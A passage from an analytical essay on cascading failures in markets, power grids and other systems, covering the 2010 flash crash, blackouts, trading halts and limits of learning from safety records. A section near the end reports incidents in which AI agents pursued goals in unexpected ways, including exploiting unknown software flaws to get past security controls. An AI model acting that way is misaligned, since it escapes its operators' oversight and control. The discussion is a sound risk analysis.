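The selling algorithm responded to increased trading volume by selling faster. High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but many of the contracts went to high-frequency traders, whose computers resell contracts soon after buying them, often to one another. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 pm, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

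A simple model shows how this could become a runaway process. Suppose that each contract the algorithm sells leads to m trades in total, as traders pass it on. The algorithm then sells 0.09 × m more contracts in the next minute. If m is above about 11, each contract sold leads the algorithm to sell more than one other, and sales keep growing without any further push. The real algorithm had a fixed total to sell, and the available figures do not give m, but the same logic applies. The rule tracked how busy the market was rather than how much selling it could absorb, which was what mattered.

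The price of the E-mini fell by about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 pm, then by another 1.7% in 15 seconds, nine times as fast. An automatic five-second halt at 2:45:28 ended the E-mini's fall.

By then the crash had spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could judge whether it was safe to continue. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but the crash worsened while people decided, because so many buyers and sellers were gone. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices had recovered by 3 pm, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

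*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines records of individual E-mini trades from the day of the crash and the three days before. It finds that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. These traders did not start the crash, but they normally hold at most a few thousand contracts and could not absorb a sale of 75,000. Their usual trading had caused no trouble on the previous days, but it became harmful when a much larger order arrived.

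This account doesn't settle how much each party contributed. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* notes that interactions between algorithms made it hard for investigators to isolate the role of any one trader or firm. Investigators had the same difficulty with a sudden swing in US government bond prices in October 2014, and the official investigation found no single clear cause.

Nobody could have stepped in during the worst 15 seconds. But the sale began at 2:32 pm, so someone at the selling firm had about 13 minutes to stop the algorithm. The firm had not set a price at which the algorithm would stop or prompt a person for instructions.

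### Crashes that last about a second

Much shorter crashes are common. Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, found 18,520 crashes and spikes lasting less than 1.5 seconds in price records from January 2006 to February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. According to *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013), they counted a crash when a share's price fell at least ten times in a row, by at least 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same pattern with rises instead of falls.

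Johnson and colleagues cite about one second as the quickest time in which a person can react to danger, and about 650 milliseconds as the time a chess grandmaster needs to realise that they are in trouble. The number of events rose sharply as their duration dropped below these times. Johnson and colleagues concluded that markets enter a different regime at these speeds, in which only machines take part. In their model, the fastest algorithms have to be simple, so many of them follow similar strategies and together push the price in one direction.

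Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) dispute this explanation in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*. The price should move in many small steps if many algorithms were reacting to one another, but mostly in one jump if one large order were responsible. They examined 5,529 such events in large US companies' shares from 2007 and 2008, using a two-second limit because their records were accurate only to the second. In 57% of the crashes and 60% of the spikes, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%. In more than 40% of all events, one order, which a person could have placed, was enough to meet the full 0.8% criterion.

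A large order is more likely to cause a jump when few other offers are waiting at nearby prices. Goldman Sachs shares had 124 of these events in 2008, while Apple shares had nine. Braun and colleagues found many gaps between the prices on offer for Goldman Sachs shares and few for Apple's.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the work with more precise records for 100 heavily traded US stocks. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, but a third of the 2021 events occurred on 28 January, almost all in American Airlines shares. Large single jumps were common in both years. The largest jumps tended to involve little trading, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices usually widened before an event began. Many events came just after the main trading session opened or closed, when traders cancel many of their offers.

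Henrichs and colleagues conclude that brief shortages of offers explain these events better than algorithms reacting to one another. The evidence favours their view for many events, but they did not have complete records of offers and do not rule out other mechanisms. Under either explanation, algorithms probably placed many of the large orders and cancelled many of the offers, since they accounted for 92% of US share trading by 2019. The dispute is about whether the algorithms' reactions to one another drive the price.

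The answer affects how well these events support Helbing's claim. A price jump caused by one order is too fast for anyone to stop, but it isn't a cascade, because no chain of events produced it. Johnson and colleagues' total is therefore good evidence that markets can move faster than people can react, but much weaker evidence that fast cascades are common. The remaining events, in which no single order moved the price by 0.5%, could include cascades.

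Most of these events also do limited damage. In the 2007–2008 records, 91% of the seconds with any event had only one. The largest cluster was eight events within one second on 10 December 2008, all in energy companies' shares. About a quarter of the prices had almost recovered after a single trade, but about 30% had regained less than a fifth of the change even after dozens of trades. According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, many market participants have stopped tracking such events because they are so frequent. An event can be far too fast for people to react to and still cause little harm if it has few ways to spread.

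### When people have time but do not see the danger

Slow cascades can do more damage than fast ones. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada lost power. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout*, traced the start to Ohio, where the alarm software of the utility FirstEnergy stopped working at 2:14 pm. The operators did not know it had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in order.

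Between 3:05 and 3:41 pm, three major lines sagged into trees and shut down, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Their load moved to smaller lines, which began to fail too. Neighbouring utilities phoned with reports of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw nothing on their screens to confirm them and did not act. At 4:06 pm another major line overloaded and shut down. The cascade then spread out of Ohio and was essentially over by 4:13.

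The last seven minutes were too fast for operators to coordinate a response across several states and a Canadian province. But they had an hour between the first line failure and those seven minutes. The Task Force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 could have averted the blackout. Operators could have done this within minutes if they had known it was necessary.

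In the delay condition, τ includes the time needed to notice and understand a problem. A failed alarm can make τ very long even when the remedy is quick, so missing information can look like a lack of speed. One way to separate them is to ask whether a person who knew everything relevant about the system would have had time to act:

| Period | Time available | Enough for a fully informed person? |
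|---|---|---|
| Mecca 2006, from the drop in flow to the first falls | Over 30 minutes | Possibly, by holding back new arrivals |
| North America 2003, from the first line failure to the fast phase | 60 minutes | Yes, by cutting demand |
| Italy 2003, between the two Swiss line failures | 24 minutes | Yes, by switching off pumps |
| US markets 2010, from the start of the sale to the halt | 13 minutes | Yes, by stopping the algorithm |
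| Iberia 2025, from the last oscillation to the voltage rise | 10 minutes | Possibly, by connecting reactors |
| Iberia 2025, from the Granada failure to full separation | 27 seconds | No |
| A crash in a single share | Under 1.5 seconds | No |

The missing information differed in each case. In Ohio, operators did not know that lines had failed. In the Italian case, Swiss operators did not know how long the second line could last. In Spain, the voltage readings were correct but did not show how close many plants were to disconnecting. Near Mecca, the change in the crowd's movement was hard to see at normal speed. This fits Helbing's warning that deadly cascades can be slow.

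Helbing's premise that people cannot react in time is therefore correct only for the last stage of several of these disasters. In all three blackouts, people had at least ten minutes before the fast stage began. Faster reactions would have done little to help operators who did not yet know anything was wrong.

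## When a system changes faster than people can learn how it behaves

Even with every alarm and display working, operators could not have fully known how the system would behave, because nobody had yet seen it under such conditions. During the 2025 blackout, for example, Spain's load shedding acted within seconds but made the voltage problem worse, because its designers had relied on experience with a different kind of failure.

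People have to learn how a system behaves before an emergency, and this can take decades if the dangerous behaviour is rare. Helbing lists rapid innovation among the drivers of instability, because it produces "unknown unknowns". If engineers change a system every few years, its operators may have to start learning again before they understand the previous version.

### How little a quiet record proves

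Suppose a system has run for n years without a disaster, and the chance of one is the same unknown p every year. Such a record has probability (1 − p)^n. If p is so high that this probability falls below 5%, the record is strong evidence against it. The highest p that the record cannot exclude in this way is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this bound for small clinical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect, and warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. After 30 years without a disaster, the bound is 9.5% a year, so a system that causes one about once a decade still has a 1 in 20 chance of producing that record. After 3 years without a disaster, the bound is 63%.

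The bound is a worst case. For a middle estimate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate. After the system has run for a time t without failure, this observer should give it a t/(t + s) chance of surviving a further time s, which means a 50% chance of lasting as long again.

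| Years without a disaster | Highest yearly chance not excluded | Chance of a disaster next year, for an observer who started from ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 25% |
| 10 | 26% | 9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Some safety requirements are far too strict for a record of failure-free operation to confirm. Critical systems on civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An observer with no prior knowledge of a system's reliability would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, before giving it a 50% chance of another billion without failure.

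### When a redesign restarts the count

If engineers redesign a system every three years and it runs for 30 years without a disaster, the strength of that evidence depends on how similar the ten versions are. If no redesign affected safety, all 30 years count, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the annual probability of disaster is 9.5%. If the latest version behaves in a new way, only its own three years count, and the bound is 63%. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity for software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested.

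A company might instead point to its record of successful redesigns. Suppose ten versions in a row have met a safety target and nothing else is known. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, the next version has a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target. The company would also have to know that the first ten versions met it, and running each one for three years without a failure is not enough to establish that.

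US telephone switches reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year, but that record came from older software. On 15 January 1990, a fault in a recent update made switches repeatedly knock one another out, and much of AT&T's long-distance network failed for about nine hours.

Repairs also have diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often are fixed first. Using test data from one command-and-control system, Littlewood and Strigini estimated the average time to the next failure after each repair. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but that average grew only 3.6-fold. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

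*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) notes that the more data analysts have on an old system, the more slowly their estimates adjust to a new one. Suppose the old version failed once in 100 years of operation, and the new one fails once every ten years. After ten years and one failure of the new version, an analyst who pools the records counts two failures in 110 years, or 1.8% a year, less than a fifth of the true rate of 10%. If the old version had instead failed ten times in 1,000 years, the pooled estimate would be only 1.1%.

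### When one event outweighs all the others

These calculations only concern whether a disaster happens. Learning how much damage to expect takes even longer if losses have a heavy tail. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) compares how quickly averages stabilize for different distributions. For one common heavy-tailed distribution with a tail index of 3, an analyst needs 543 observations to match the precision of 30 from a bell curve. At an index of about 1.14, the analyst needs more than a billion extra observations.

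Nuclear power has one of the longest accident records of any modern technology. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014 and estimated the cost of each. The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 accounts for almost 60% of the total cost. At the end of 2010, after more than six decades of accidents, the average yearly cost was less than half the average over the full record.

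Accidents became less frequent over those decades. Among those that cost at least $20 million, the median damage also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, though better reporting of small accidents may explain part of this fall. But the tail of the damage distribution grew heavier, with an index of only 0.5 to 0.6. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012), an earlier analysis of 99 events, found that the rate of incidents fell by about 70% after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, with no significant change in the tail.

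The two studies disagree about whether the tail changed, but neither found that it became lighter. Safety measures prevented many incidents but did not make those that still occurred less likely to grow into catastrophes. The measures also left engineers with fewer small accidents to learn from.

### People in charge of simulated systems

People learn little from experience if they misread it. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied this in simulations, which he described in *The Logic of Failure*. In one experiment, 12 people governed Tanaland, an invented region of East Africa, for ten simulated years. They had almost unlimited power but could use it only six times. Most improved medical care and the food supply at first, but the population then outgrew its resources, and famine followed.

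In another experiment, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a small town modeled with about 2,000 linked variables. Successful mayors asked why things happened and tested their assumptions more often than unsuccessful ones, who tended to treat their first guess as a fact. This is a correlation, so asking questions may have been a sign of ability more than a cause of success.

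The management researcher John Sterman used a simpler system, the beer distribution game, in a 1989 study. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and brewery. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place their own with the next player up the chain, but orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case ordered but not delivered costs $1. Customers buy 4 cases a week at first and 8 from the fifth week on, but only the retailer sees what they buy.

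That one small change disrupted the whole chain. Across the 11 teams Sterman analysed, the brewery's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never bought more than 8. The average team incurred costs of $2,028, about ten times the $204 it would have incurred with a well-tuned ordering rule.

Sterman found that players gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. In a simplified example, a shop aims to keep 12 cases in stock, deliveries take four weeks, and weekly demand rises from 4 cases to 8. For four weeks the shop receives 4 cases a week and sells 8, so it ends up 16 cases below its target. A manager who counts the orders on their way asks for 4 extra cases a week, which makes up the shortfall. A manager who looks only at the stock asks for 4 extra cases, then 8, 12 and 16, a total of 40. If this manager keeps ordering this way, the stock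 later reaches 52 cases, more than four times the target.

Afterwards, many players thought that customer demand had swung up and down. The players had caused the swings themselves, so they learned something false from the experience.

Later experiments tested possible remedies. In 2014 Rachel Croson and colleagues, including Sterman, kept customer demand constant and told all the players so, but orders still became unstable. Diana Wu and Elena Katok found in 2006 that training improved players' understanding of the game, but improved the chain's performance only if players could also talk to one another. In a 1993 study, Mark Paich and Sterman had people repeatedly manage a simulated new product from launch to maturity. Their average results improved with practice, but strong feedback in the market hurt their performance, and practice did not reduce that harm.

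Real managers have more time, better data and software that tracks outstanding orders, so the tenfold cost is a poor guide to costs in real breweries. But players had advantages that real managers lack: the rules never changed, results came within an hour or two, and mistakes harmed nobody. If people often draw the wrong lesson under those conditions, the operators of a real system may misunderstand it even when they have a long record of its behavior.

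### Sandberg's argument about differences in speed

Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, argues that technical processes will increasingly outrun the people and institutions that control them. The argument has five steps:

1. Computing will become much faster. Current switches are about 100,000 times slower than the limits that ordinary matter allows.
2. Competition rewards speed. In trading, a lead of one millisecond may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.
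3. A controller has to keep up with the process it controls. If it falls behind, it may lose control suddenly.
4. The time people need to make sense of a new situation and deliberate about it stays roughly the same.
5. Gaps therefore grow between technical processes and the means of controlling them, and between those processes and human decisions about what they should achieve.

The problem of learning does not depend on the first step, which is a forecast about hardware. How often a system changes matters more for learning than how fast it runs. A market whose computers never get faster can still become unfamiliar if banks keep inventing new contracts.

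Control theory supports the third step for machines, and Sandberg extends it to institutions by analogy. An empire cannot hold a province if rebels can build an army before troops arrive from the capital, which is why empires gave power to local governors. Societies also have layers that change at different speeds. Constitutions change more slowly than laws, and laws change more slowly than policies and fashions. The slower layers can guide the faster ones only while people can observe what the faster ones are doing. Sandberg suggests that a break between layers may have contributed to the 2008 crisis, because regulators did not understand the new financial instruments.

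Handing fast decisions to machines only partly answers the fourth step. Sandberg accepts that it can work for routine decisions with clear rules, but points out that an automatic trading halt stops only the events its designers described. Neither people nor machines can sensibly decide before they have the information they need, and faster computers do not make evidence about rare disasters accumulate any faster.

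Sandberg's analysis is conceptual and includes no new measurements. It gives good reasons to expect speed gaps to cause trouble, but it does not establish how wide the gap is in any particular institution or that it is growing everywhere. Faster computing also helps those in control, and Sandberg notes that state surveillance has grown faster than computing power.

### Learning without a disaster

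People can learn from near misses, which are more common than disasters, but counting them may not lower the upper bound on the yearly risk of disaster. Suppose a plant has one near miss a year for 30 years and none becomes a disaster. Applying the formula for quiet years to these near misses gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the chance that any one of them becomes a disaster. At one near miss a year, the upper bound on the yearly risk is also 9.5%, the same as from counting quiet years.

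Near misses help because each one shows how a failure can start and which protection stopped it, so engineers can fix the weakness and test that protection separately. This works well for repeated, recognisable faults, but less well when a disaster needs a combination that has never come close to happening, like the rare pairs of firms in Ecuador's supply network.

Many copies of a system also build a record faster than one. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights when *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argued that confidence can grow in stages. Regulators first need enough evidence to trust a small fleet for about six months. Those flights then provide evidence for trusting a larger fleet for the next six months, and so on. Regulators also need good reasons to trust the design at the start, because someone with no prior knowledge of the system would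 give it only even odds of getting through each doubling of total experience without a failure.

This is a strong answer for aircraft, which seldom make one another crash. It is weaker for the world financial system, because there is only one to observe, and for systems where size itself creates the danger. In May's model, a system of 100 components can be stable while one of 112 components with links of the same strength is unstable, so a successful small trial may not show what happens at full scale.

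Analysts can measure the risk of nuclear accidents by pooling data from different reactors, provided they test whether the pattern has changed, as it did around 1980. Some experts on nuclear power disagree, arguing that every reactor is unique and so statistics cannot measure the risk. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns even though their clients differ and learn from their mistakes.

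Organisations with good safety records show that people can learn to run dangerous systems. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" often cite air traffic control and US aircraft carriers, where people train constantly, take small errors seriously and repeat similar operations thousands of times. Their success is good evidence that learning can keep pace with slow change, but weaker evidence that it can do so when systems change before anyone has had much practice. Researchers also chose these organisations because nothing had gone badly wrong, and until January 1990 the telephone switches would have looked just as reliable.

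Simulation can supply practice that real life does not. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. But more runs cannot settle whether the test set-up is right. Nuclear engineers had the same difficulty with models of how accidents might unfold. Sornette and colleagues found that accidents costing over a billion dollars were about 100 times as frequent as influential models from the 1970s implied. Defenders of the method reply that many such models deliberately exclude external events such as earthquakes. That would excuse the method, but the results would still have misled anyone who took them for the total risk.

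Fast systems have an advantage because they produce many small events in a short time. Sandberg agrees that they reveal internal faults quickly, but not faults that depend on people or the outside world, which still move slowly. Small events can also help analysts estimate how often larger ones occur, as the records of US electricity distributors did. The estimate fails if the largest events follow a different pattern. Wheatley and colleagues found signs of this in nuclear accidents, where the most extreme releases of radiation were larger than the rest of the record would predict.

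### AI in software operations and infrastructure

Three publications from 2026 apply these concerns to AI. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, discusses a proposal to let AI agents respond first when software breaks and call a person only if they cannot fix it. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases. The danger is a complex failure that the agents make worse by trying to repair it before anyone steps in. People would then have to understand both the original fault and what the agents had done to the system, perhaps while the agents kept intervening.

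Hochstein cites as evidence a talk by OpenAI about security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In these incidents, agents pursued their goals in ways people did not expect, including by using previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls. This supports the point that agents can surprise the people who run them. Hochstein describes no case of a failed repair, so that part is still a forecast.

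People may also have little time to learn how any one version of an agent behaves. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) explains that a reliability assessment applies to a particular configuration, which includes the model, its instructions, its filters and the data it can retrieve. Changing any of these can invalidate part of the assessment.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that operators of power, transport and communications systems in the United States are adopting AI faster than they are learning to manage its risks. AI helps run the power grid and also needs electricity, so the two are becoming interdependent. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in or reverse a bad decision.

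The paper compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and notes that they still struggle with the resulting cyberattacks. It also cites several large failures of cloud computing services as evidence that relying on a few providers is risky. The utilities are a good example of people adopting a technology decades before they learn how it behaves. They are weaker evidence that AI will cause cascades, because most utilities kept working while they learned.

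## Ways to stop a cascade, and what they cost

Some protections work even against failures that nobody foresaw. A fuse cuts off an overloaded circuit whatever caused the overload. Other remedies slow the cascade down, make components harder to knock out, or bring help before the damage spreads, and each has its own price:

| What the remedy changes | Examples | How it limits a cascade | Main cost |
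|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Fuses, splitting a grid into islands, size limits, fewer connections | Lowers the branching ratio or caps the total damage | Help cannot cross a cut link either |
| Speed | Transaction fees, trading halts | Lowers the growth rate or gives people time | Useful activity slows down too |
| Components | Spare capacity, diversity, backups of a different design | Lowers the branching ratio or the correlation | Expense, and a margin that people tend to use up |
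| Response | Early repair and aid | Shortens the time in which a failure can cause others | Many false alarms |

### Cutting links

Suppose each failure can spread along three links, with probability 0.5 on each. The branching ratio is 1.5, so a cascade may take down most of the system. If every link has a fuse that works four times in five, the ratio drops to 0.3, and a cascade that starts with one failure averages 1.4 failures in total. Even unreliable fuses help, because the ratio falls below 1 once more than a third of them work.

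Helbing recommends isolating the affected part of a system during a cascade, if feedback is quick enough. If it is not, engineers can build in weak points where a break does little damage, such as fuses and car crumple zones. Helbing also suggests sparser networks and limits on a system's size.

A fuse helps only if the failure would have spread through the link it cuts. Disconnecting an overloaded line spreads the failure, because its load moves elsewhere. When one of the two lines feeding a town failed, the other shut down to prevent damage, and the whole town lost power. Cutting off customers who used 20 of the town's 120 megawatts would have reduced the load to the 100 that the surviving line could carry.

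*Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (Motter, 2004) tested a similar sacrifice in the model where every pair of nodes exchanges traffic along the shortest path. The networks had 5,000 nodes, including a few large hubs, and every node had 50% spare capacity. Removing the five most heavily loaded nodes set off a cascade that left about 6% of the network connected. When Motter also switched off a suitable number of lightly loaded nodes immediately after the first removal, before any overloads, about 60% stayed connected.

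This works because a node at the edge of the network creates more traffic than it handles. Suppose such a node forwards nothing for others, exchanges one message in each direction with each of the other 4,999 nodes, and is on average four steps from them. Each message passes through an average of five nodes, counting both ends, so the node's messages add about 50,000 units of load to the network. Only about 10,000 of those fall on the node itself. Switching it off removes the other 40,000 from the rest of the network and hardly affects the routes between other nodes.

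Switching off nodes can stop a cascade, but switching off too few leaves it running, and switching off too many does more damage than the cascade would. When Motter removed more than about 40% of nodes, nearly all the damage came from the removals themselves. Cutting links also worked. With the same spare capacity, removing the links whose traffic had risen most left about six times as much of the network connected as no defence did.

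Switching off nodes requires no construction, which is why Motter calls the strategy "costless", but it deliberately cuts service to customers on up to 40% of the network so that the other 60% can keep it. This is worthwhile only if the cascade would otherwise have taken down 94%. Whoever makes that decision needs a map of the loads and has to act before the first overloads occur.

Cutting links in an emergency can contain a cascade, but it may also block help. In 2003, the Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes after it lost its last connections to its neighbours, along with the imports it depended on. In 2025, cutting the lines between Spain and France protected the rest of Europe. Whether a connection helps or harms a grid depends on which side has power to spare, and automatic protection has to cut or keep it within seconds.

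Permanently separating regions caps the size of the worst disaster, but it also means paying every day for extra reserve equipment that is usually idle. Suppose ten regions each have an independent 1% chance of losing a 100-megawatt plant on a given day. If the regions are separate, each needs 100 megawatts in reserve, or 1,000 in all. If they are connected, they can share a reserve of 100 megawatts, which is enough unless two or more plants fail on the same day. The probability of that is about 0.4%.

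### Friction and time

Friction (damping) resists movement away from equilibrium. In the pair of components that push each other, a coupling of 1.2 and a damping of 1 make the shared movement grow at rate 0.2. An operator who responds only to the last measured deviation can keep the pair stable if their response delay is below 5 time units. Raising the damping to 1.1 halves the growth rate, which doubles the permissible delay to 10 time units. Raising it above 1.2 removes the instability.

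Slowing every process in the system equally only gives people more time; it doesn't make the system stable. If every process ran at half speed, the cascade would grow half as fast, but the push would still exceed the damping.

Helbing's example of friction is a transaction fee that applies only when financial markets fall. The fee would discourage panicked sellers, but also the buyers who might end the fall, so it could easily be the weaker kind of remedy. Helbing cites no test of it.

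A trading halt pauses the whole process. US exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after the October 1987 crash. They first used them on 27 October 1997, when a fall of about 4.5% triggered a 30-minute halt. Prices fell further after the market reopened, and a second halt closed it for the day. Staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, found little evidence that the market had run short of buyers, so they concluded that the thresholds were too low.

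The exchanges then raised the first threshold to 10%, which was too high to stop the flash crash of 2010. Under the current rules, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. Trading stops again if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day if it reaches 20%.

### The four halts of March 2020

The 7% threshold came into play four times within ten days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) gives these figures:

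| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The mechanics of the halts worked. All 9,000-plus listed securities stopped trading in time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The weakest point was the link to the futures market, where staff halted trading manually about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

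The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm, since prices were less volatile after trading resumed. This evidence is weak on its own, because prices might have settled anyway after a turbulent opening. The industry was also judging its own rules, since the group consisted of exchanges and other market bodies, advised by large trading firms.

Two academic studies partly support this. *Circuit breakers and market quality* reports that share prices stabilised and trading became cheaper after the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility and wider gaps between buying and selling prices immediately after reopening. But it also found more trading, especially more buying of the shares that had fallen most.

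On all four days in March 2020, the index fell further after the halt than before it. This does not mean the halts failed. A halt can interrupt sales that trigger other sales, but it cannot change bad news, and there was a lot of bad news that month.

Halts in single shares, which US markets introduced after the flash crash, may be more disruptive. Moise (2023) found that these halts interfered with trading and fragmented the market during the COVID-19 crisis.

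### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

A trading halt prevents investors from selling, so anyone who may need to sell that day has a reason to do so before the halt begins. Those sales bring the halt closer. Traders call this the magnet effect.

A simple calculation shows why it could be strong. Suppose the price moves at random, with a typical daily move of 4%. The chance that it reaches the threshold within the next half hour is then:

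| Distance from the threshold | Chance of a halt within 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 0.7% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 65% |

These figures assume that nobody reacts to the threshold. If people do react, the rule can create the positive feedback it was meant to interrupt. When the growing risk of a halt makes some people sell, the price drops, which raises the risk further and makes others sell.

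*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a full model of this process and reports support for it in trading data. The study used trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose and further falls became more likely. But large falls usually bring volatility and heavy trading even where no halt exists, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold adds.

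Other evidence counts against a magnet effect. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020. The MWCB Working Group also saw no magnet effect, because the index went past 7% after reopening and then settled at levels unrelated to either 7% or 13%. But the magnet effect concerns how fast prices approach a threshold, not where they end up, so this second argument does not address it. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, which left almost no approach to study in those cases.

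The clearest case of a halt that went wrong is from China, which in January 2016 introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days. *China's regulators change rules* (Kohlmann, 2016) reports that the rule took less than 30 minutes to close the market the second time, and that the regulator suspended it that same day.

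A spokesman for the regulator said that the halts were not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to China Economic Review's *Mainland stock exchanges suspend circuit breaker after disastrous first week*. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility.

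Vereckey reports Chen's explanation that the threshold was too tight for such a volatile market. If prices move at random and a typical daily move is 2%, a 5% fall should happen on about one day in 80. If a typical move is 3%, it should happen on about one day in ten, making halts part of ordinary trading. The two Chinese thresholds were also close together, as the American ones had been in 1997, so investors who came back after the first halt had good reason to fear a second.

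There may be better triggers for trading halts. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in theory that a halt triggered by volatility instead of price would weaken the magnet effect. Chen thinks regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading, and saw no obvious ones in March 2020. On that view, the American halts worked smoothly but may not have been necessary.

### Spare capacity and backups

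Spare capacity lowers the branching ratio because a component that has it can take over a failed neighbour's load. But spare capacity usually gets used up. If demand for electricity grows by 2% a year and nobody builds new lines, a margin of 30% lasts about 13 years. A company also has a reason to use the margin sooner, since idle capacity earns nothing.

A backup helps much less if it can fail for the same reason as the main system. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail with probability 1%. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a design flaw they share, both fail together about once in 900 cases, and however many pumps of the same design are added, all of them will still fail together at least once in 1,000. Helbing therefore recommends that a backup work on different principles from the main system.

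Diversity lowers correlation more generally, as it did when Kohli gave simulated trading agents different settings. It costs money, because people have to design, stock and understand two kinds of equipment. It also leaves less experience with each design. A record of 300 years without a disaster is evidence that the yearly risk is at most about 1%, but if two different designs share those years equally, the upper limit for each is about 2%.

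### Small failures and large ones

Preventing small failures can make large ones more likely. For example, a fibre bundle with strengths spread evenly from 0 to 1 can carry at most 0.25 per fibre, and many fibres break before the load reaches that limit. If we replace every fibre weaker than 0.5 with one of strength 0.5, nothing breaks until the load reaches 0.5 per fibre, twice the old limit. Just above that, half the fibres fail, the others have to carry more than 1 each, and the whole bundle fails.

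The new bundle is much safer at the old load. It becomes dangerous only if its users respond to the lack of breaks by adding load until something breaks.

Carreras, Dobson and Newman argue that power grids tend to stay near a critical load, an idea known as self-organised criticality. In their models, this happens because demand grows slowly and engineers strengthen the grid after blackouts. Some measures against small blackouts can then raise the risk of large ones, partly because fewer small blackouts lead to fewer upgrades. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) suggests that constant small upgrades to meet rising demand may also hold a grid just below the load at which blackouts become frequent. It also examines maintenance strategies that could move a grid away from that point.

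The data support this only weakly. The main evidence is that blackout sizes seem to follow a power law, which other mechanisms can also produce. Weron and Simonsen analysed 19 years of North American blackouts in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* and questioned whether self-organised criticality describes them. The low branching ratio in line outage records does not suggest a grid at its threshold either.

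Models also give conflicting results. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, note that more recent models produce either very small or very large blackouts, with little in between. They reconcile this with the results of earlier models by showing that the distribution of blackout sizes depends on the lines' spare capacity and on the rule for how overloaded lines fail.

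None of this tests the trade-off directly. A direct test would compare grids that suppressed small blackouts with similar grids that did not, over decades. Until that is done, the trade-off is a reasonable warning about how people use safety margins, but a poor argument for letting small blackouts happen.

### Early help, and where to send it

Repairing components quickly lowers the branching ratio, because a failed component has less time to harm others. In Helbing's infection simulation, doubling the recovery rate from 0.4 to 0.8 would halve the ratio from 0.8 to 0.4.

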